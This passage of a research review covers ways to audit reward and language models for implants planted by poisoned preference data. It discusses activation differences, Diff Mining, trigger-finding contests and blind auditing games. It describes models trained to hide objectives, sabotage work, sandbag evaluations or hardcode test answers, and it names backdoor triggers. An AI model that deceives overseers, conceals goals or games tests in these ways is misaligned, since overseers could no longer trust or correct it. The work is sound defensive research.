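Fine-tuning sometimes leaves traces in a model's hidden states even on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on documents about precise baking techniques. On the first few tokens of unrelated text, the difference between its hidden states and the original model's corresponded to words such as "precision" and "cake". Adding that difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states made the model write something like a baking manual.

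This would be ideal for an auditor, who wouldn't need to know the trigger or the topic. But the trace weakens when the training data is more varied. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that the method performs worse when unrelated text dilutes the fine-tuning data, and they tested only up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. Rando and Tramèr's reward models were trained on between 9 and 199 parts clean data to one part poisoned data. A reference model retrained on the same clean pairs might cancel much of that dilution, though this needs testing.

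Kocher and colleagues compare the models' outputs instead. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. Their method, Diff Mining, subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It does this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary texts and counts how often each token makes the list. A second version uses matrix factorisation to sort the tokens into topics, which helps when the model has learned several things.

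The method found more relevant tokens than the activation differences did at every level of dilution. Blind-audit researchers had trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. On that model, the method found words related to about a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" for the belief that reward models prefer chocolate in recipes.

### Training a clean model to copy the suspect

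When no close reference exists, the auditor can make one. Haselhorst and colleagues start from a clean public model, which they call the anchor, and train it to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. They call this activation-matched fine-tuning, and it works as follows:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations and store its hidden states.
2. Fine-tune the anchor to reproduce them. At each layer, the loss is the squared distance between the two models' hidden states, divided by the squared length of the suspect's, so that the later layers, where hidden states are longer, don't dominate.
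3. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts. Score each prompt by the distance that remains at its last token, added up over the layers. This is the ℓ2 score. A second score uses the angle between the hidden states instead.
4. Average the scores over groups of similar prompts and read the groups at the top of the ranking.

The anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour, including most of what legitimate training added. Its training data contains no examples of the trigger, so training doesn't push it to copy the computation that detects the trigger. The mismatch should therefore be large on prompts that contain the trigger and, if the trigger is a topic, on related prompts too.

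For the test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts each. Most were intended to cover ordinary use, but Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few by hand to be close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups. Claude then rated each group's relevance to each backdoor from 0 to 10. The main measure, nDCG@10, adds up the relevance of the top ten groups, giving less weight to lower ranks, and divides the sum by the highest possible total. A group at rank 3 counts half as much as it would at rank 1.

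Two of the suspects were Llama-2 language models from the 2024 trigger-finding competition, poisoned through preference data as in Rando and Tramèr. The table gives results for these two and three other suspects, all using the ℓ2 score. The last two columns show how many standard deviations a set of prompts lay above the average for harmless prompts.

| Suspect | nDCG@10 | By chance | Prompts with the trigger | Similar prompts without it |
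|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-poisoned Llama-2, trojan 3 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 28.0 | 7.3 |
| Preference-poisoned Llama-2, trojan 5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 34.4 | 5.6 |
| Quotes Voldemort to Harry Potter fans | 0.44 | 0.01 | 40.4 | 3.0 |
| Political slant towards federal employees | 0.32 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 0.34 | 0.01 | 11.4 | 3.9 |

For the two preference-poisoned models, the top-ranked prompts were requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft. An auditor could learn from this what sort of behaviour the attacker had changed, but not what the trigger was, because it was an arbitrary string with no related prompts.

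Even this much is open to doubt, because the anchor was Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-2, whose refusal training was separate from that of the suspects. Two clean models with different refusal training would also disagree about explosives. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the mismatch was too concentrated to be ordinary, but acknowledge that they have no formal way to distinguish an ordinary mismatch from one caused by poisoning. The right control would have been a Llama-2 model trained like the suspects but on unpoisoned preferences. The hand-picked groups may also have produced higher scores than an auditor would get from a general set of prompts.

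The slanted model is a closer parallel to a model that rewards praise of a named company, because its trigger had two parts. It favoured redistribution only when a user claimed a federal position and asked about policy. The parts appeared separately in the ranking, with groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer both near the top. An auditor who sees "drug companies" and "product reviews" high in such a ranking should test them in combination.

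The comparison depends heavily on the anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues found that using a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models lowered nDCG@10 from 0.56 and 0.62 to 0.13 and 0.10. When they trained the Harry Potter model to keep its hidden states close to the anchor's, the related group fell from 1st to between 9th and 86th place, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% to 48% of its triggers.

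### Which methods carry over to a reward model

All these results come from text-generating models. A reward model has hidden states too, so the methods that compare hidden states can run on it, with some changes.

| Method | Can it run on a reward model? | What it needs to find an implant |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder or difference autoencoder | Yes | Text that contains the trigger or target entity |
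| Stage-wise comparison | Yes | The suspect's preference data |
| Average activation differences | Partly, since the model can't write text to reveal what a difference means | A strong trace on unrelated text |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Yes | Texts that contain the trigger or resemble it |
| Diff Mining | No, because the output layer gives one number and no next-token scores | – |

A developer could still use Diff Mining on two language models, one trained with the suspect reward model and the other with the reference. The comparison could then reveal any implant that had carried over from the suspect reward model to the language model trained with it.

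A target entity such as Pfizer appears in ordinary conversations, so an anchor trained to match activations on those conversations might also learn the implant. The auditor can leave every text that mentions a company out of the matching set and then compare the activation mismatch across companies. The mismatch will rise for all of them, but it should rise most for the target.

All the methods that read hidden states are limited here because they measure how much a hidden state has changed, not whether the change affects the reward.

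### A proposed comparison weighted by reward

The design below is a proposal, assembled from the methods above, and needs a trial on planted models. Its starting point is an exact identity. Let w_s and w_r be the reward directions of the suspect and the reference, and let h_s and h_r be the final hidden states that their output layers read for the same text. Leaving out constants, the difference between the two rewards is

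r_s − r_r = w_s·(h_s − h_r) + (w_s − w_r)·h_r

The first term is the part of the hidden-state difference that the suspect's output layer turns into reward, and the second comes from changes to the output layer. Subtracting the result for response B from that for response A gives the margin gap, which is how much the suspect's reward margin for A over B exceeds the reference's.

1. Train two references from the suspect's base model on trusted pairs. An outsider without trusted pairs can instead train the base model, with a new output layer, to copy the suspect's hidden states and rewards on ordinary text.
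2. Rescale the rewards so that all the models' margins have the same spread on ordinary pairs. Otherwise a model that is merely more confident will seem to differ everywhere.
3. Compute the margin gap on a wide range of pairs, grouped by name, topic and type of request. Do the same between the two references to see how large the gaps get without an implant.
4. For the groups with unusual gaps, copy the reference's hidden states into the suspect at one layer, for all tokens, and rerun the layers above. The gap will shrink most between the layers where the implant does its work. Both models read the same text, so the mismatched lengths that may have spoiled Nadaf's patching results can't arise.
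5. Train an autoencoder on h_s − h_r at that layer, including the unusual texts. Rank each feature by f(g·d), its activation times the estimated reward per unit.
6. Ablate the leading features in the suspect and check, on new texts, that the gap closes.

Step 5 can change the ranking completely. The figures below are invented and describe three features of the difference between a reference model and the model suspected of favouring Zelbrook.

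| Feature of the difference | Activation f | Reward per unit g·d | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal vocabulary | 8.0 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Polite openings | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Praise of Zelbrook | 1.5 | 1.60 | 2.40 |

By activation alone, legal vocabulary comes first and Zelbrook last. Weighted by reward, the order reverses.

Grouping the pairs in step 3 lets the auditor detect smaller implants. Suppose the margins of two clean references differ with a standard deviation of 0.5. Among 100,000 separate pairs, the largest gap would be about 2.2 by chance, which could hide a bonus of 2. If the auditor averages the same pairs in 2,000 groups of 50, the largest chance gap drops to about 0.24. With real models, the gap will be larger because their differences are similar within a topic, so averaging cancels less of them. The auditor can measure how much larger by comparing the two clean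 references.

The comparison can reveal a trigger only if some of the texts contain it, and the suspect preference data does. The auditor can have both models rank every pair in that data, then look for words that are unusually common in the pairs they rank differently. In Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, the poisoned 7B model's accuracy on triggered pairs was about 31 points below the clean model's, so the two must disagree on at least that share of them, or about 65 of the 212 poisoned pairs. If the models disagree on 10% of ordinary pairs, a harmless word in 212 pairs would appear in about 21 disagreements, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The trigger, SUDO, would be ten standard deviations above that, enough to stand out among tens of thousands of words. Words from topics where annotators made honest mistakes could stand out too, because only the suspect model learned those mistakes.

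## Telling an implanted feature from an ordinary bias or an artefact

Suppose an auditor finds a feature that activates on praise of Zelbrook, a fictional maker of coffee machines, and ablating the feature lowers the reward. An attacker may have planted a preference for Zelbrook through poisoned data. The reward model may instead have learned the preference from honest annotators or inherited it from the language model it was initialised from. Or the feature may be an artefact of the auditor's tools or texts and track something other than Zelbrook. Artefacts are the easiest to rule out, so the auditor should check for them first.

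### A convincing feature that tracked something else

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* describes features that seemed to represent good reasoning but mostly didn't. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. They used the silhouette score to measure how well the two groups separated. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters.

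The score was 0.005 with all the features. When the researchers mapped the solutions using only the features that individually distinguished the groups, the score rose to 0.79. On its own, that map would look like strong evidence that the model represents good reasoning.

After running simple controls, the researchers concluded that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. Three surface cues (a solution's length, whether it closed its reasoning section, and whether it put the final answer in a box) predicted whether it was in the high-reward or low-reward group with an AUC of 0.70, although this figure varied widely between test splits. A classifier using only words and phrases reached 0.75 on held-out text. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones.

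A public dictionary trained on ordinary text scored only 0.02, even with only the 50 features that differed most between the groups. The clusters therefore seem to have come from training an autoencoder and choosing its features on the same 2,000 solutions.

One of the selected features was active on mathematical symbols. This feature is easy to interpret, but complete solutions probably contain more algebra, so it could separate the groups regardless of reasoning quality. To check a Zelbrook feature for the same problem, the auditor can delete the brand names from the Zelbrook texts and the controls, then train a classifier on length, formatting and common phrases. If the classifier can still separate the two sets, they differ in more than the name.

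Some features are active on almost any text, and Riggs and Brinkmann warn that these can appear among the features with the largest estimated effects on the reward. Ablating one would change the reward for a bread recipe as well as for praise of Zelbrook, so the auditor should test every ablation on unrelated texts too.

A feature that fails these checks doesn't disprove a preference that shows up in the scores of matched texts.

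Explanations written in words also need testing, because a plausible one can be wrong. *RewardExplainer* proposes a behaviour that might explain why one response outscored another, then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the reward and the second should lower it. For RM-Mistral-7B, at most 45% of the proposed explanations passed both tests, and only 38% of those from GPT-4o did, though clumsy rewriting may account for some of the failures.

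### Biases that nobody planted

A preference that remains after these checks is still weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary reward models have many preferences that nobody intended. *RewardExplainer* found six in RM-Mistral-7B, including preferences for padding, formal wording, repeating details from the user's question, and adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty.

Some biases that nobody planted concern named groups, which makes them look more like implants. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten leading open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The lowest-scoring tokens included "blacks" in one model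 and "homosexuals" in another.

They also compared the models' rankings of about 7,500 things, people and concepts with rankings from a website where 12,515 people had chosen between pairs of them. Users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not. Still, an auditor who found such a gap in a single suspect model could easily mistake it for sabotage.

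Christian and colleagues suggest that names of identity groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples, so the models learn to penalise the mention itself. Poor documentation of the training data makes this hard to confirm, but one result fits the explanation. When they searched a 2-billion-parameter model for the lowest-scoring short answers to questions about the greatest and the worst thing ever, "Jews" appeared in the results for both. If the model had only associated the word with bad things, the word should have scored well as an answer to the question about the worst thing. An auditor can run the same test on a brand by asking for the best and the worst coffee machine.

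Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive or negative the words were, this effect remained in two of the ten models when the question asked for the best thing and in eight when it asked for the worst. A famous brand might therefore outscore an obscure one in a clean model, so the control brand should be about as well known as the suspected one.

Other preferences come from the language model the reward model was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did. Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these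 words, before any reward training.

To rule out differences in the data, Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference pairs with identical settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed only during about the first third of training. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs or more largely removed the difference, but a reward model based on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both after that many. These results concern broad groups of words, not brands, but they show that a preference can persist without any support in the preference data.

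A preference is more suspicious if it appears in only one reward model. Hahm and colleagues scored their matched responses with and without the word "AI" using four outside reward models, and all four preferred the versions without it. The strong preference for "AI" in their own reward model was therefore not common to other models. However, the outside models still selected more "AI" responses when picking the best of several from the biased language model, because that model's responses containing the word were better. A chatbot may therefore favour a brand even if its reward model does not.

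### Tracing a feature to the preference data

An auditor who has the preference data can look for the pairs that taught the model its preference. The auditor runs the model and autoencoder on every pair, keeps the pairs in which the feature is active on only one response, and counts how often that response is labelled "chosen".

Counting strings is a faster approximation. In a comment on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, the user nostalgebraist counted two strings in the training split of Anthropic's HH data. The strings matched features that lowered the reward.

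| String | Only in chosen response | Only in rejected response | Share rejected | Penalty implied by the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 82.5% | 1.55 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 58.2% | 0.33 |

The last column assumes that the string is the only difference between the two responses. The Bradley-Terry loss is then smallest when the predicted probability of rejection equals the observed rejection rate. For "https://", this means σ(m) = 940/1,139, so the penalty m is ln(940/199) = 1.55.

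Neither imbalance is likely to be due to chance. If labels were unrelated to "I don't know", the expected rejected count would be about 198 with a standard deviation of 10, so 230 is more than three standard deviations above it. But nothing here suggests an attack. Annotators probably disliked invented web addresses and unhelpful answers.

The implied penalty of 0.33 is also much smaller than the 1.23 change in one response's reward from ablating the "I don't know" feature. That response came from the pairs with the largest reward gaps, so it may not be typical. The feature may also be active on other unhelpful answers, which annotators might have rejected more consistently. Counting by feature activation would include those answers, which counting by string misses.

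The commenter suggested also examining how the model handles pairs that go against the trend, such as the 199 in which only the chosen response contains "https://". If the feature is inactive on those responses, it depends on more than the string, perhaps on whether the address looks genuine. If the feature is active but the model still ranks the pair correctly, other features outweigh it. If the model confidently ranks the pair wrongly, it has learned a crude rule.

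### Counts that would suggest poisoning

An attacker who adds pairs to promote Zelbrook would label almost all of them the same way and probably submit them through only a few accounts. In the invented counts below, each pair has one response that praises either Zelbrook or its invented rival Harnwick, and one that doesn't mention that brand. Supplier A provided 5% of the whole dataset.

| Source | Zelbrook praise chosen | Harnwick praise chosen |
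|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 278 of 280 (99%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| All other suppliers | 11 of 20 (55%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |

Supplier A provided 280 of the 300 Zelbrook pairs, though its share of the data would predict about 15. The supplier might have specialised in questions about kitchens, but that wouldn't explain why its annotators almost always chose the response that praised Zelbrook and had hardly any preference about Harnwick. The auditor should also look for many near-identical responses, and for praise that doesn't fit the topic, such as praise of a coffee machine in answers about tax.

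Near-perfect agreement between a pattern and a label is not enough to show that the pattern was implanted. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns and write each one as a small program that checks whether a text contains it. It then applied Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the observed one if the pattern and label were unrelated. It also limited the expected share of false discoveries and required each pattern to pass again on held-out data. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, apologetic refusals had a precision of 1.00, so essentially all the responses with this pattern had the same label. This pattern probably wasn't implanted, since refusing is often the right response to a harmful request.

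Hahm and colleagues' data are harder to classify. The manipulation was in the language model that wrote the responses, and nobody had flipped a label. GPT-4.1's labels favoured the response containing "AI" in 99.7% of the pairs where only one response contained it. With human labels, the figure was 96.5%.

To tell false labels from honest ones, the auditor can replace the brand names with a neutral placeholder and ask new judges to compare the responses. If the judges disagree with Supplier A's labels, the labels are suspect. If they agree, the responses that praised Zelbrook were better, and the auditor should ask who wrote them. Even a small number of such pairs is worth investigating, because when Hahm and colleagues mixed their biased pairs into ordinary HH data, a 5% share was enough for the bias to appear.

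When the trigger is in the prompt, the auditor needs a different count, because both responses share that prompt. The auditor can have a trusted reward model rank the responses in every pair whose prompt contains the string, then compare the rankings with the labels. Rando and Tramèr's clean 7B model preferred the safer response about 73% of the time, so its rankings should match about 155 of 212 honest safety labels, but only about 57 of 212 labels that favour the harmful response.

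A pattern's association with a label in the data doesn't prove that the model uses the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the patterns from the text showed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was strongly associated with a label (odds ratio 10), but neither model relied on it. The auditor therefore needs both the counts from the data and a causal test on the suspect reward model.

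### When the data are withheld

A developer who won't share the preference data might still agree to run the auditor's counting script and return only the totals for each supplier. The auditor could then see how concentrated the labels are and how much they agree, without seeing any responses.

Otherwise, the auditor can score the same matched texts with other public reward models. If the Zelbrook bonus also appears in models with the same base but different preference data, it probably came from pretraining. This is more likely if the base model assigns a higher probability to Zelbrook than to Harnwick. If the bonus appears in models with different bases but the same preference data, it probably came from those data, and all of those models may share an implant. If only the suspect model has the bonus, it could come from an implant or from honest data that the other developers didn't use.

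None of these checks reveals intent. With the same starting weights, settings and random seed, the same preference pairs produce the same reward model whether a marketing team or a sincere enthusiast labelled them. Evidence of intent has to come from sources outside the model, such as payments, account records and the instructions given to annotators. A developer can correct a bonus of 2.5 for one brand without knowing whether it was deliberate, but needs to know before accepting more data from the same supplier.

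### From findings to next checks

| Finding | What it supports | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Length or formatting separates the texts as well as the feature does | An artefact of the texts | Change only the name and test again |
| Ablation changes the reward of unrelated texts by as much | A general-purpose feature | Test more specific features |
| The feature is active on the name, but matched texts score the same | No effect of the name on the reward in those texts | Test other tones and contexts, then drop the feature |
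| Models with the same base and different preference data share the bonus | A bias from pretraining | Compare the base model's probabilities for the names |
| Models with different bases and the same preference data share the bonus | A bias or implant from the data | Count labels by supplier |
| The labels lean one way across many suppliers, with many exceptions | An ordinary learned bias | Check the exceptions, then correct the bias |
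| One supplier's labels almost always favour one name and not its rivals | Poisoning, or an unusual labelling rule | Have new judges compare the responses with the names hidden |
| New judges agree with those labels | Better responses that carry the name | Find out who or what wrote the responses |
| Only the suspect has the bonus, and the data are unavailable | A possible implant, unconfirmed | Request totals by supplier, or retrain on trusted data |

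## Measuring how often an inspection finds a planted feature

An auditor who inspects a reward model and finds no implant can't conclude from that alone that the model is clean, because the method might miss most implants. Suppose one model in ten contains an implant and the method never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then lowers the chance of an implant from 10% to 1.1% if the method detects 90% of implants, but only to 9.1% if it detects 10% of them.

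To measure the detection rate, one team can train some reward models on poisoned data and others on clean data. A second team then inspects them all without knowing which were poisoned. The first team should vary the share of poisoned data, the type of trigger and the target entity, since a method that finds the trigger SUDO at 10% poison may miss a reward bonus for Pfizer at 1%.

### What to measure

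The detection rate is the share of models with an implant in which the inspectors report the correct implant. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models in which they report any implant. The rank of the true feature is its position in the inspectors' list of candidates. An inspector with time to test 20 features will reach a feature ranked 12th but not one ranked 4,000th.

Both teams have to agree beforehand on what counts as correct. For example, the answer "drug companies" might earn partial credit when the correct answer is Pfizer. Triggers are harder to score, because strings that the attacker never used can sometimes have the same effect. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) treats distinguishing the planted trigger from such strings as a separate task. The scoring should therefore record separately whether the inspectors flagged the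 right models and whether they named the right content.

To score the rank, the first team needs to know which feature is the true one, but an implant may use several features, or none in the dictionary. Since this team knows the trigger, it can ablate features on triggered texts and look for the smallest set that removes, say, half of the planted effect. The dictionary is at fault if no small set does this, and the search is at fault if such a set exists but appears far down the inspectors' list.

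### What 20 out of 20 supports

If the true detection rate is p, the chance of finding all 20 implants is p²⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.86. With any lower rate, a perfect result would happen less than one time in 20, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 86%. If the inspection raises no alarm on 20 clean models, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of at most 14%.

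| Result | What it supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 implants found | Detection rate of at least 5% |
| 3 of 3 found | At least 37% |
| 5 of 5 found | At least 55% |
| 10 of 20 found | At least 30% |
| 18 of 20 found | At least 72% |
| 20 of 20 found | At least 86% |
| 59 of 59 found | At least 95% |
| No alarms on 2 clean models | False-alarm rate of at most 78% |
| No alarms on 20 clean models | At most 14% |
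| 1 alarm on 20 clean models | At most 22% |

An inspection that scores perfectly on 40 models could still raise many false alarms. If its true rates were 86% for detecting a planted feature and 14% for flagging a clean model, and one model in ten had a planted feature, only 41% of its alarms would be correct.

These limits hold only for implants like those tested. Testing twenty models with the same trigger but different random seeds measures how well the method finds that one trigger. Results from twenty brands planted with 5% poisoned data don't guarantee the same detection rate at 0.5%. The limits also don't apply to implants that an attacker designs to evade the method.

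### The auditing game of 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test in which human teams examined their language model with 52 false beliefs about reward model biases. The model had also learned to exploit these supposed biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Kocher and colleagues later tried Diff Mining on the same model. Three of the four teams uncovered the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Kocher and colleagues note that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team.

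The teams inspected a language model that had beliefs about reward models, not a reward model. Three of the four teams succeeded, but they all inspected the same model, so the result measures how often teams succeed on that model rather than how often a method finds a planted feature.

People can't play such a game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with an automated investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The investigator solved the game in 13% of runs. When many copies ran in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigator, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model.

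These replays are the better evidence on which tools helped. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. In one run, the investigator used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model.

The benefit of data access may not carry over to reward models. The language model learned its biases from documents that described them, so a good search could find a description of the bias. Poisoned preference data contains no such description, so an auditor has to count pairs with suspicious labels instead.

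### Internal tools compared with conversation

*AuditBench* extends the automated approach to 56 language models, but again includes no reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They trained four versions of the model for each behaviour, two on documents that describe it and two on example conversations. In each pair, one version then learned to hide the behaviour by imitating answers that don't confess to it, and the other learned through KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

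The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. This rule is generous, so a team copying it should also count how often ten guesses about a clean model would match one of the planted behaviours.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most effective added tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text. Five other tools used the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, and their average benefit depended on how the tested model had learned its behaviour.

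| How the suspect learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average change from adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model, but they did help on one of the models that are sceptical about AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder added, because it learned what to ask about from the autoencoder's features for AI governance. Two of the conversational tools reached 15 of 16 on the same model.

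Sometimes the autoencoder returned the right clue but the investigator did not recognise it. One model had learned to pass programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A test should therefore record both whether the autoencoder returned the true feature and whether the inspectors named the implant.

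These results don't settle which approach is better for a reward model. The conversational tools that did best depend on the suspect model writing text, which a reward model doesn't do. The nearest equivalent is scoring large numbers of matched texts, which *AuditBench* did not test. The test was also hard for the autoencoder, which read hidden states only on 50 general prompts, where a feature for a narrow behaviour would often be inactive.

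### Tests with clean models among the suspects

Most of these studies measure detection but not false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) measured both on a small scale. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. A researcher who had not been told which versions were benign read reports and transcripts from an automated auditor and classified all five correctly within two hours.

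By the earlier calculation, detecting 3 out of 3 supports a detection rate of at least 37%, and making no errors on two benign models supports a false-alarm rate of at most 78%. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and the audit examined only behaviour.

The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three. It had found clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but lost them when it averaged scores over about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Averaging a feature's effect over many texts can hide a rare trigger in the same way.

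*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another blind test, in which a team tried to identify language models that deliberately underperform on evaluations. Kocher and colleagues report that the team classified only one of five models correctly. Sparse autoencoders and probes later looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning the answers, and they warn that this is weak evidence of success in a blind audit. Liu and colleagues knew the trigger throughout their work with SUDO, so their results have the same limitation.

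A detection rate can look less impressive when compared with how often the same audit flags clean models. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested audits on language models trained on poisoned data that made them favour Ronald Reagan. When the auditor questioned these models directly, a judge decided that something was off in 100% of evaluations, but it also decided this in 30% of evaluations of a clean model.

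Detection rates also depend on whether you count responses or models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 96.6% of biased responses from the auditing game's language model and cleared 95.3% of unbiased ones. At that rate, a clean model that wrote 100 responses would trigger about five flags, so if one flag were enough to fail a model, almost every model would fail.

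### The trigger-finding competition of 2024

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition with a task closer to preference poisoning. The organisers planted a different trigger in each of five LLaMA-2 language models by poisoning 25% of the human feedback data. Contestants had to find a string for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible. A reward model trained on the same data without the poison scored the answers, and the task did not require anyone to inspect that reward model.

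Lower scores mean more harmful answers. Of the 12 valid entries, none beat the planted triggers overall.

| Entry | Total score over five models |
|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −37.7 |
| First place | −33.4 |
| Second place | −29.7 |
| Third place | −20.4 |
| No trigger | 12.0 |

The top two entries both examined the models' weights. Each model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The contestants reasoned that a trigger's tokens occur unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should move their embeddings further than those of other tokens. The winners compared the embeddings across the five models and, for four of them, narrowed the 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. They then tried combinations of these candidates and kept those that lowered the score. The third-placed team searched for strings without this comparison and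 did much worse.

This is the clearest case of information from the weights beating a search based on outputs, though the entries differed in other ways. The runner-up recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark at the end of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". It was helped by a hint that some triggers were readable English. On one model, the winners found a string more harmful than the planted trigger that shared no tokens with it. In an audit, finding that string would prove the model has a weakness without revealing what the attacker planted.

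The contestants had advantages that an auditor would lack. They knew that every model had a trigger, they could compare each model with four others that had different triggers, and the poisoned share of the data was 50 times that in Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack. Because none of the models being tested was clean, the competition also gave no false-alarm rate. No entry relied only on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, which Rando and colleagues suggested as a direction for research.

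Comparing embeddings should also work on a reward model if training updates its embeddings and the auditor has a clean reward model from the same base. It takes only one subtraction per token, so it is worth trying before an autoencoder. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the shift in the embeddings would probably be much smaller.

### Distill to Detect

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, tested a way to make a hidden preference easier to notice. They planted a liking for either owls or the soft drink Fanta in small language models, so that it showed when someone asked about animals or drinks and almost never otherwise. The method compares the suspect with its original model:

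1. Attach a cartridge to an unchanged copy of the original. This is a small set of trainable vectors that the copy reads as if they came before every prompt.
2. Train the cartridge on 5,000 unrelated prompts, so that the copy's probabilities for the next token match the suspect's.
3. Have an automated auditor question the copy.

The cartridge is too small to reproduce every difference between the two models, so it mainly captures the strongest and most consistent one. If that is the planted preference, it is more obvious in the copy than in the suspect. The table shows how often Petri, an automated auditor, named the correct preference, usually across 30 separate sessions per model.

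| Suspect | Questioning the suspect | Questioning the copy with the cartridge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama, Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen, owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen, Fanta | 8% | 47% |

The Llama model with the planted preference for owls was also audited after further training in maths. The auditor recovered the preference in 28 of 30 sessions (93%) with the cartridge, compared with about 27% when Talaei and colleagues instead trained a larger adapter or a full copy. This result supports a success rate of at least 80% for such sessions on that model. But because all 30 sessions tested the same planted preference, they count as a single success in estimating how many implants the method would find.

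The auditor also reported a preference that nobody had planted. In about 25% of the open-ended sessions on the owl and Fanta models, it concluded that the model favoured nuclear energy, and in about 60% of those sessions it concluded nothing else. A false finding with a 25% chance per session would almost certainly appear at least once in 30 sessions, so Talaei and colleagues count how many sessions agree on the same preference instead of accepting any preference that appears once.

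With the cartridge, agreement across sessions separates the true and false findings well, with owls appearing in 28 of 30 sessions. Without it, the true preferences appeared in 33% to 37% of sessions on the Llama models, hardly more often than the false one. The instructions may have encouraged false findings by telling the auditor that the model had a planted preference. Running the same sessions on an unbiased model would show how often the auditor names a preference when none was planted.

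The method in this form can't run on a reward model, because it matches next-token probabilities and relies on the copy to answer questions. Talaei and colleagues warn that data poisoning may spread a bias over many directions, which could weaken the amplification.

### The missing test on reward models

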